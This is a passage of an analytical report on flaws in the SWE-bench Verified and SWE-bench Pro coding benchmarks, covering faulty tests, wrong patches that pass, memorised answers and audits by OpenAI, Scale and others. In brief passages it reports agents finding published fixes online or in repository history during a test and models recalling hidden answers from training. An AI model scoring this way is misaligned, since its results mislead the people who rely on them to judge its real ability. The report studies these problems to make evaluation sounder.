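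Both teams looked for faults among tasks that models failed, where faults should be most common, but they selected those tasks differently. OpenAI included tasks that o3 solved in only some runs, so it had 138 candidates, compared with Brand and Denain's 85. Applying Brand and Denain's 35% fault rate to 138 tasks gives about 48 faulty tasks, or 10% of the benchmark. The choice of tasks can therefore account for the increase from 6% to 10%. The rest of the difference, from 10% to 16%, comes from OpenAI's reviewers finding faults in a larger share of the tasks they checked.

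With a sample of 40, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 59%. Brand and Denain were not especially lenient either: they counted a task as invalid because its issue mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. The gap may exist because six engineers per task notice more than two researchers do.

A much lower figure comes from maintainers of projects in the benchmark. They examined 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch among them on only one issue, or 3.7%. (Passing patches had the opposite problem: maintainers would have turned down about half of them.)

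The 3.7% doesn't measure how many tasks are faulty, because rejected patches include many wrong answers to fair tasks, and a model can also write a wrong patch for an unfair one. The sample was also not random, and it was so small that the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, so their sample could not have included the Pylint or SymPy task.

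Even so, sampling may not explain the whole difference. Suppose a model fails half of the 500 tasks, including all 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. A third of its failures would then be on faulty tasks, so a random sample of 27 failures should include about nine of them. Either these three projects have unusually fair tests, or the models' patches for the faulty tasks were mostly wrong anyway. If the patches were mostly wrong, repairing the tests would raise scores by much less than 16 points.

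*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes an attempt to measure that effect by having a language model loosen tests that seemed too strict. The resulting score changes are upper bounds, because a patch may be wrong in the part that the loosened test no longer checks.

A fault rate of 5–16% is large compared with the gaps between models at the top of a leaderboard, but an impossible task lowers every model's score by the same amount. Overly strict tests therefore distort the scores more than the ranking, as long as no model has learned the hidden details in training.

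### Wrong patches that pass

Tests can also be too weak. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, looked for wrong patches by reading them. They took 251 patches that GPT-4 had written in a harness called SWE-agent and that had passed all the tests in the full SWE-bench. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 78 of the patches (31%) to be incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong part of the code. For another 82 (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Excluding both groups lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%. (The paper also gives a corrected score of 5.49%, which matches the result of counting as correct another 35 passes that the team had not examined.)

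Brand and Denain argue that the second group shouldn't count against the agent, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix and many projects ask them to. A copied solution still repairs the software, although it is poor evidence that the model could have found the bug itself. On Verified, the same agent passed 112 tasks. The researchers judged 25 of its patches incorrect or incomplete and found the solution in the issue or discussion for another 37. Excluding both groups lowers the score from 22.4% to 10.0%, but excluding only the 25 bad patches lowers it to 17.4%.

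Reading patches is also error-prone. One of the paper's examples of an incorrect fix is GPT-4's patch for Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to make Django's ordered set, which stores its items as dictionary keys, reversible. According to the paper, the gold patch reverses the dictionary and GPT-4's reverses only the keys, so their outputs differ. But in current Python, reversing a dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two patches appear to be equivalent.

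#### Running more of the project's own tests

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch that breaks something elsewhere can still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran each project's complete test suite on passing patches from three agents. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, enough to lower the agents' scores by 4.5 points.

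They then used a small OpenAI model to write tests that reveal where a patch behaves differently from the gold patch, and found differences in 29.6% of the passing patches. Two good fixes can differ in ways that the issue leaves open, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They were certain that 28.6% of the 77 were wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for another SymPy issue. With a certain setting off, SymPy failed to create an ordinary point and gave an error about "imaginary coordinates", though the point had none. The agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever the setting was off. This removed the error, but it also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Combining both kinds of evidence, the researchers estimated that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by about six points.

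#### Writing new tests

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to find where a project's tests needed additions and to write them. When a passing patch and the gold patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers reviewed the case. One task requires the plotting library seaborn to handle missing values when it fits a curve to x and y data. The original test covers only data with values missing from both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removed missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length, so a missing value in x alone would cause an error.

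The team found that 26 tasks in Verified had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed those tests were wrong. It also found a bug in the grading software, which identifies passed tests by searching the test log for their names. The software sometimes treated a line of description as a name, and fixing this exposed 79 wrong passes. The two groups overlapped slightly, so the team corrected 169 verdicts in all, and 11 of the 45 leaderboard entries changed rank. At the top, an Amazon agent had led an agent called devlo by 0.8 points, and the corrections left them tied. The original lead was only four tasks, too few to be good evidence that Amazon's agent was better.

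Some of the same researchers later searched for weak tests much more aggressively. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, worked in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes tests from the issue and the gold patch, then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of the gold patch. A program traces which nearby lines affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for lines that no test has run.
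2. GPT-5 writes altered versions of the gold patch that still pass the original tests. A majority of three model judgements decides whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. GPT-5 adds tests to reject the versions that behave differently, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

The team ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches by the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), across 251 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The second-place agent's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, which put it in first place, 3.2 points ahead of the former leader. Reliably separating two models on 500 tasks takes a gap of about 3.5 points, so neither the old nor the new order of these two agents is well established.

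The 19.8% probably includes some correct patches. The team inspected the new tests by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests enforced details of the gold patch. It corrected those tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. The paper describes 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of valid patches that the tests reject.

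The paper's main example shows why the second share is hard to determine. An issue asks for Django to pass a database password through an environment variable, a named setting that programs can read and that must contain text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but 25 passing patches don't, so they fail a new test in which the password is a number. Converting it is more robust, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't include this case, so OpenAI's auditors could reasonably have classed the test as checking unstated behaviour. Including the test may reject a valid reading of the issue, but leaving it out may let careless code pass. More testing can't settle which is worse, because the issue description is incomplete.

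#### Starting from the description

In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by writing tests from the task description. An AI agent lists the description's requirements, inspects a passing patch, and writes a test for any requirement the patch seems to violate. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it, the inspected patch fails it, and a second agent confirms that the description requires the tested behaviour. The team ran GPT-5.6-sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, twice on each of the 500 tasks, and the model passed 805 of the 1,000 runs. The method refuted 61 of those passes (7.6%), lowering the score from 80.5% to 74.4%.

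On three other benchmarks, the team's own full audit refuted only about half of the passes that SWE-ABS rejected. The audit can also be wrong, but this result adds to the suspicion that SWE-ABS is too strict.

The table below compares the results for Verified. For the UTBoost row, the SWE-ABS team ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches.

| Method | Passing patches judged wrong | Average drop in score |
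|---|---|---|
| Reading the patches (Aleithan and colleagues) | 22% | 5.0 points |
| Full test suites and generated tests (Wang and colleagues) | about 11% | about 6 points |
| UTBoost | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
| TESTJACK | 7.6% | 6.1 points |

These percentages come from different agents, so they should not match exactly. UTBoost's is low because its tests caught wrong patches on only 10 tasks in this comparison. Three different methods found a drop of five or six points, which is probably the best available estimate of how much wrong patches inflate a score on Verified. For a model that scores 80%, about one pass in fourteen would be a wrong patch.

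### Small fixes in familiar projects

Even with perfect tests, Verified would cover only a small part of software engineering. Every task is in Python. Brand and Denain report that nearly half of the tasks come from Django and more than 80% from just five projects. About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are new features, and 4% reorganise existing code. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

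Most of the fixes are also small. The reviewers in 2024 estimated how long each would take an experienced engineer who knew the project:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |

Only three tasks had estimates above four hours. The estimates may be too low. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers fix four of the issues in the shortest category, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four issues are too few to correct the whole table, but the number of lines changed also suggests that most of the work is local repair.

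Almost half of the tasks come from Django, so a model that knows Django's structure well has an advantage on them. This also makes the scores less certain than the simple margin of error suggests. A company with private code in another language can't assume that the advantage will carry over.

The benchmark tests some skills relevant to formal verification, such as finding where to make a change in a large codebase and fitting it to the surrounding code, but it doesn't test whether a model can write a specification or a proof. A formal specification names the required functions in advance, so a fault like the one in the Pylint task would be visible to the model from the start. An incomplete specification could still let a wrong program through, as in the `common` example.

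### Who still reports the score

OpenAI stopped publishing Verified scores in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI has since audited for faults too. The SWE-bench team maintains the official leaderboard site, but in May 2026 the newest items in its news list were about other benchmarks. Researchers still use Verified, for example in the TESTJACK results from October 2026.

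Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page is useful because the group runs the models itself instead of collecting scores from their developers. It uses only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own computers, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with scores on all 500. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80.0%. If the 16 omitted tasks are all among its failures, the same patches score 82.6% on Epoch AI's version.

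## Experiments on whether models remember the answers

OpenAI also dropped Verified because models had seen some of the answers in training. This is hard to avoid, because AI companies train on public code and usually take a recent copy of each project. A copy made after the maintainers fixed a bug contains the fix, even if nobody collected the benchmark itself. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, found all 12 of Verified's projects and 78.9% of the gold patches in The Stack v2, a large public collection of training code that runs to September 2023. Release notes and discussions of the bugs are online too.

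Training data can raise a score in several ways. A model may reproduce a fix from memory, in which case the pass is no evidence that it could fix a new bug. It may know Django's code well without remembering any particular fix, which is a real skill but of little use on a private codebase. Or it may have practised on similar tasks, which could improve its coding in general or only its score on that benchmark.

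### What OpenAI's questioning recovered

For every task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's description, gold patch and tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

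All three models reproduced details of some tasks. From a task's ID alone, Gemini 3 Flash produced the patch for a bug in Django's username rules, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. GPT-5.2, given part of a description, produced the two lines that Django's maintainers had added to the login code:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
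    return
```

OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. In the gold patch, they come after a step that looks for the username under another name, such as an email address. GPT-5.2 put them before that step, which could reject valid users on a site where people log in by email.

OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model recalled, so the results don't show how much recall raised any model's score. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often models recalled tasks. Human experts revealed each task's description piece by piece and checked whether the model supplied details it had not yet received. Every model did so on more than 65% of the tasks, and every model recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

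Models don't necessarily remember a fix because it is public. *Inquest* (2026) asked a model to name the files changed by the fixes for 1,000 public issues. The model got none right from the issue number alone and 1.6% when it also had the title. OpenAI's questioning was more persistent, but SWE-bench's tasks have probably also appeared online far more often than ordinary bug reports.

The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are better evidence that memory can produce a pass. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not an explicit requirement in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a parameter of that name, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and the model implemented it. A developer who had read the release notes for Django 4.1 would have had the same advantage. If all 31 passes depended on such knowledge, it would account for 6.2 points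 of the model's score. But some may have been good guesses, and recall may also have helped on fair tasks.

### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without any code or list of files, and asked them to name a file that the gold patch changed. They repeated the test on other SWE-bench tasks, on issues mostly newer than the benchmark from the same 12 projects, and on issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch.

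| Tasks | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models | Average where the issue names no file or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 69% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 39% |
| Seven other projects | 55% | 50% | 37% |

These numbers come from the paper's charts. Its text gives 50–68% for the newer issues, where the chart has 43–59%, and a maximum of 53% for the other projects, where the chart has 56%.

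Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both individual tasks and the 12 projects in general. If the charts are right, they support only the conclusion about individual tasks. General familiarity with the 12 projects should also have helped on their newer issues, but models did no better on those than on issues from seven other projects. The comparison is imperfect because newer issues may involve code written after a model's training, and guessing is harder in a project with more files. The researchers compared repository sizes for some of their test sets, but not for the seven other projects.

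A model can name the right file without being able to fix the bug, so the team also tested memory of the code itself. They deleted the functions that each gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's output matched the real code, compared with 18.2% on the newer issues. But a fixed function is mostly identical to the buggy one, and the Claude models' output was only a few percentage points closer to the fixed version. Most of the overlap therefore shows memory of the function rather than of the fix.

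In a third test, models saw only the code just before each changed passage. They reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of tasks. The test did not include newer tasks for comparison, and some fixes are so short that a model could write the same line without having seen it.

### Disguising the repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues had agents attempt Verified's tasks in disguised repositories. The researchers reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, changed the order of functions within a file, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands back to the original names so that the usual tests could grade the patch. The team also ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to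 confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |

Gemini's score fell the most, partly because the team tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. Most of the agents' extra work was navigating the codebase. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch.

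Renaming removes useful information as well as familiarity, though. Any programmer can infer from the name `QuerySet` that the class has something to do with database queries, whereas `LedgerSuite` is misleading. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization* (2026), changing the file paths shown to the open model Qwen2.5-14B cut its success at finding the buggy file from 62.3% to 42.0%. This result has the same difficulty, because a path is useful even to someone who has never seen the project.

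To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, but this is weak evidence that the disguise doesn't add difficulty. On Verified, it lowered the model's score by about a quarter. A similar proportional drop from 17.27% would be about four points, and the standard error of a score on 110 tasks is 3.6 points, so a drop of that size could easily have gone undetected.

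Lost familiarity probably still explains part of the fall, which matters to anyone with private code, including someone who verifies programs against a company's own definitions. A private project is unfamiliar to the model but usually has sensible names, so its penalty is likely to be smaller than the table suggests.

### Did recall cause the passes?

The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once without the benchmark's tasks, and compare the scores. Training a large model twice is very expensive, so researchers look for indirect signs of memorization.

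If models rely on recall, they should do worse on tasks newer than their training data. In the original SWE-bench paper, Jimenez and colleagues compared models' results on tasks from before and after 2023, giving the models the files to edit. Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones, and most other models showed similarly small differences. GPT-4 fell from 1.96% to zero, but they had tested it on only a quarter of the tasks. They took the result as a sign that models were not simply reproducing later versions of the code. Because the models solved so few tasks, the comparison could have missed a large relative effect, and it is weak evidence about models that solve most of the benchmark.

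Comparing models' patches with the real fixes may also provide evidence. In *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, 44 of 204 passing patches shared no line with the real fix, and the pass rate didn't depend on a bug's age or a project's popularity. But a model can remember the idea of a fix and write it differently. A matching patch doesn't prove recall either. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) notes that some issues state the fix and that some agents find it in the repository's history.

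Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve nine Verified tasks five times each, in separate sessions, from the issue text alone. For each of two Django tasks, the same two that GPT-5.2 and Gemini had recited in OpenAI's tests, the model produced five identical patches within seconds and without any analysis. In separate runs with the repository, all ten attempts on these tasks passed the tests. Both fixes are only two lines long, so the model might have worked them out without remembering them, but a patch also has to include the neighbouring lines, which Claude could not see. On the Astropy task, Claude Opus 4.5 had recited details of the fix, but Opus 4.6 wrote five different patches and, in the runs with the repository, failed the tests every time. Recall can evidently vary between versions of a model, and reciting part of a fix doesn't guarantee a pass.

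Wu and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how memorization affects scores. They first tested whether a model had trained on a project by checking if it could complete rare words in the project's code. They then checked whether the gold patch was still in the project when the model's training data ended. If later changes had removed or rewritten it by then, they treated the task as clean. On open models with known training data, the method was right most of the time.

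The second column of the table gives each model's pass rate on the clean tasks. Long tasks make up a larger share of these than of the full benchmark. For Doubao-Seed, a ByteDance model, 14% of the clean tasks are estimated to take one to four hours, compared with 8% of all 500 tasks. The last column corrects for this by weighting the clean results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty.

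| Model | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, adjusted for difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 71.8% | 64.4% | 67.7% |
| Doubao-Seed (2025) | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

After the adjustment, a large gap remains for GPT-4, but the gap shrinks to 4.1 and 1.2 points for the two newer models, which is about the size of the standard error. Wu and colleagues also report that scores on the one-to-four-hour tasks fall by a relative 20% or more, but this result is based on very few tasks. Doubao-Seed solved 9 of its 25 clean tasks of that length, compared with about 11 at its usual rate.

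This method can underestimate contamination, because a model may have seen an older copy of the code or a discussion of the fix. Newer Claude models reproduced more code exactly in Liang and colleagues' tests, but in Wu and colleagues' data the gap between all tasks and clean tasks is smaller for newer models. The gap is probably smaller because a model gains nothing from remembering a fix it could have worked out anyway.

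### Practising on similar tasks

A model can also benefit from training on a problem that differs from a test problem only in wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call this soft contamination. They searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for such duplicates of programming problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from the contest site Codeforces. Companies filter copies of benchmarks out of their training data mostly by looking for matching text. None of the filters the team tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

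The team then trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of MBPP. This comes close to the ideal experiment, though on a small model and with a concentrated dose:

| Extra training | MBPP, half with duplicates | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% (all of MBPP) | 46.4% (all of MBPP) | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Reworded duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
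| Similar problems, not duplicates | not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the problems the model had seen and hardly at all on the others. This shows directly that a model can pass because it has seen the answers. Reworded duplicates had a smaller effect on the problems they matched, but they raised HumanEval scores by almost 12 points. For code, practice on similar tasks seems to have helped on another benchmark, at least one with equally short Python problems.

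The researchers found a narrower effect on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in the form of stories. They mixed duplicates into the training of three small models at a rate estimated from real training data. These models scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles that had no duplicates than the same models trained without any duplicates. In their earlier experiments with larger doses of duplicates, Olmo 3's score on a related detective benchmark did not change, though it started close to chance. The 10-point gain may not apply to SWE-bench, because the tasks are so different.

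### Scores above the apparent ceiling

A model that failed all 82 tasks OpenAI judged faulty could score at most 83.6%. About six weeks after OpenAI's audit, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. A commenter in *claude mythos system card preview*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the Verified score as 93.9%, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The commenter had assumed that scores would level off well below 100%. At 93.9%, a model fails only about 30 tasks, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 of the 82.

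Several explanations fit:

- The tasks may be less faulty than OpenAI thought. Brand and Denain's estimate of 5–10% would put the ceiling at 90–95%.
- OpenAI described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, and a better model may pass some of the extremely difficult ones by inferring what the maintainers would have done from the surrounding code.
- The model may have learned the hidden details in training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with `edit_only`.
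- It may have found some answers during the test.

According to a summary of the system card on Hugo Bowne-Anderson's site, Anthropic tested for recall by having a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch came from memory. The model looked for copied code and comments but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then recalculated the scores under increasingly strict limits on that probability. *Benchmark Contamination*, on the same site, reports that Mythos Preview stayed well ahead at every limit, so copied patches probably don't explain the whole improvement over earlier models. The result is less informative about the 82 faulty tasks, because a model can remember one function name and write the rest itself, producing a patch that doesn't look copied.

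### Tasks newer than the model

A benchmark can avoid recall by using tasks published after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench does this with problems from programming contests. It records when each problem appeared, so a user can calculate a model's score on the recent ones alone. A sharp drop in scores on problems published after the training data ends would suggest that recall had helped on the older ones.

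*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applies the idea to GitHub issues. The best agent solved only 19.25% of the tasks, while leading agents at the time solved more than half of Verified. Contamination can't account for the whole difference, because the tasks and projects differ too. The best agent also did slightly better on projects that SWE-bench uses (22.96%) than on others (18.89%), although the others were generally smaller and simpler. Using recent issues keeps the answers out of the training data, but a model can still be familiar with the project.

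Testing a model only on tasks newer than it is also doesn't rule out practice on similar tasks. LiveCodeBench takes some of its problems from Codeforces, and a new contest problem may need the same method as an old one. Newer models have fewer tasks released after them, so their scores are less precise. With 110 tasks, a difference of several points may be chance. Each new batch needs checking for faulty tests, as SWE-bench Verified did. Once the tasks are public, they can enter the next model's training data.

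## SWE-bench Pro: a harder replacement and its faults

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for Verified, but it had withdrawn the recommendation by July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that estimated about 30% of the tasks were faulty. Scale AI, which built the benchmark and also provides evaluation services to AI developers, has since repaired or removed most of the public tasks. An agent with web access can also sometimes find the published fix while it works, a weakness in the scores that better tests can't correct.

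### Longer tasks with written requirements

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and divided them into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Scale keeps the tasks private for later checks |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Scale keeps the code private but publishes scores |

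The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The licences are only a deterrent, because the code is as easy to download as Django's. The commercial part is better protected against contamination, since Scale bought the code from startups that had never made it public.

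SWE-bench Pro's tasks are longer and more varied than Verified's. They cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and no project supplies more than about 100 of them, whereas nearly half of Verified's tasks come from Django. SWE-bench Pro leaves out very small fixes, and its average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files. In Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two lines changed.

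Scale starts from pairs of consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project. Many commits come with little explanation, so people write each task description from whatever the developers left behind. One task is to add a feature to Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, so that it tries Google Books when Amazon has no data on a book. A *problem statement* describes the feature in the style of a GitHub issue. A list of *requirements* adds details that the hidden tests check. For example, if Google returns more than one match for a book's ISBN, the program must log a warning and import nothing. Where the tests call new functions, an *interface* gives their names and locations. An interface would have made Verified's Pylint task fair by naming the `get_annotation` function.

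Under tight limits on steps and cost, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the problem statement. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. But the requirements also settle design questions that a programmer would otherwise have to think through, so the score is a poor guide to how a model handles a vague request. Settling these questions in advance makes the benchmark closer to formal verification than SWE-bench Verified is, though the requirements are in English and the tests check only some cases.

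### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but the two figures come from very different set-ups. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 steps and $2 per task, and 25.9% at high effort under the same limits. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the official leaderboard, lists GPT-5 at high effort with 41.8%, from a run with up to 250 steps and no cost limit. The looser limits therefore added about 16 points, more than a quarter of the 57-point rise.

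Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 has the top score on Scale's leaderboard, 61.5%, so the 80.3% must come from somewhere else, probably an AI company's own tests. Morph, which sells services for coding agents and collects such figures, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 80.0%. Comparing GPT-5's 41.8% with Muse Spark's 61.5% is fairer and still suggests a large improvement, although Scale ran the two models in different harnesses.

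Models do worse on the commercial code. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. Some comparisons exaggerate the drop. Morph compares Claude Sonnet 4's 42.7% on the public tasks with its 9.1% on the commercial ones, but the 9.1% appears to come from a run with the tight limits, under which the model solved only 17.6% of the public tasks.

Among newer models, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public part and 43.4% on the commercial part, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.9% and 47.1%. Their order reverses on the commercial part, but each score there has a margin of error of about six points, so the two models may be level. The drops don't prove that the models memorized the public tasks, since the startups' tasks may also be harder. Still, the commercial scores are more relevant than the public ones to someone choosing a model for private code.

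### How many tasks are faulty

OpenAI began its audit with an automated filter that reviewed each task's description, its tests and several models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty, and two reviews followed. In one, AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the project examined each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks faulty, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the other, five experienced engineers looked at each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks faulty, or 34.1%.

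The faults were mainly of four kinds. Some tests require a particular implementation, and some descriptions omit behaviour the tests check, both of which the Verified audit had also found. Other descriptions are misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an Open Library task whose description specifies one space while the hidden test requires two. Other tests are too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

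The two reviews differ mostly in how many tasks they flagged for weak tests, which produce false positives. The agents judged weak tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers in 9.4%. The other faults produce false negatives, where a good solution is rejected. The agents and engineers found these to be the main fault in similar shares of the benchmark, 23.3% and 24.7%.

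The true number could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter let through, or lower, because the engineers saw only flagged tasks and may have expected to find something wrong. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to criticize the benchmark, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, more than 20 points behind Claude Fable 5, in the AI companies' own figures.

An independent auditor had reached a harsher conclusion the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. After reviewing 100 random tasks with Claude's help, the auditor judged SWE-bench Pro much worse than Verified. Weak tests were the most common fault. For example, one task is to let people join a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an address. A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has the opposite fault. Flipt's developers had mistakenly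 made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The hidden tests date from before they corrected this, so a program that handles the condition properly fails.

#### Datacurve's error rates

Datacurve, a startup with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, measured how often the tests wrongly accepted or rejected models' patches. According to VentureBeat, it picked 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The tests had accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of the trials and rejected a correct one in 24%, so they were wrong in about a third of the trials. One patch was rejected because the tests imported an internal function by name, the same problem as in the Pylint task.

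If these rates hold for the whole benchmark, wrong verdicts lower the average score by about 15 points. The 24% is a share of trials, whereas OpenAI's similar figure is a share of tasks. A trial counts towards the 24% only if the model's patch was right, so the share of unfair tasks would have to be higher. If the errors are concentrated in particular tasks, the sample is effectively the 30 tasks rather than the 900 or so trials, and the estimate's margin of error is about 15 points in either direction.

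Datacurve benefits from the comparison, since the same judge found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1% on DeepSWE. It has published its data and the agents' full records, so others can check the judge's decisions.

#### Scale's repairs

Scale also has a commercial interest in the benchmark, but its count of defects is the most detailed. Scale and Reflection AI, a model developer, released a corrected public set in September 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

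AI agents first looked for mismatches between descriptions and tests, and for failed runs in which the model had made a reasonable attempt. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged tasks. If the hidden tests checked a behaviour that the description left out, the engineers added it to the description, but did not change tests to fit a description. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new description alone, and the team kept the edit only if that solution passed. This is a much stronger check than reading an issue alongside its tests, which is how reviewers approved the faulty tasks in Verified.

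The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the original set, but far fewer were unfair. For 223 of the 480, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of all the project's tests. In 156 tasks (21% of the original set), the tests required something that the description omitted or contradicted, which is close to the 23–25% from OpenAI's two reviews.

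### Why a score can exceed 70%

On OpenAI's figures, a model that solved every task except those that reject good solutions would score between 75% and 77%. The maximum score can be above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are faulty, because some of the faulty tasks have weak tests, which make a task easier than it should be and so don't lower the maximum.

Models can also pass some of the unfair tasks, as Claude Mythos Preview apparently did on Verified. Dan and colleagues report on 27 tasks with repaired descriptions. Before the repair, 18 of them had been solved by none of the model set-ups the team tried, so at least one set-up had solved each of the other nine.

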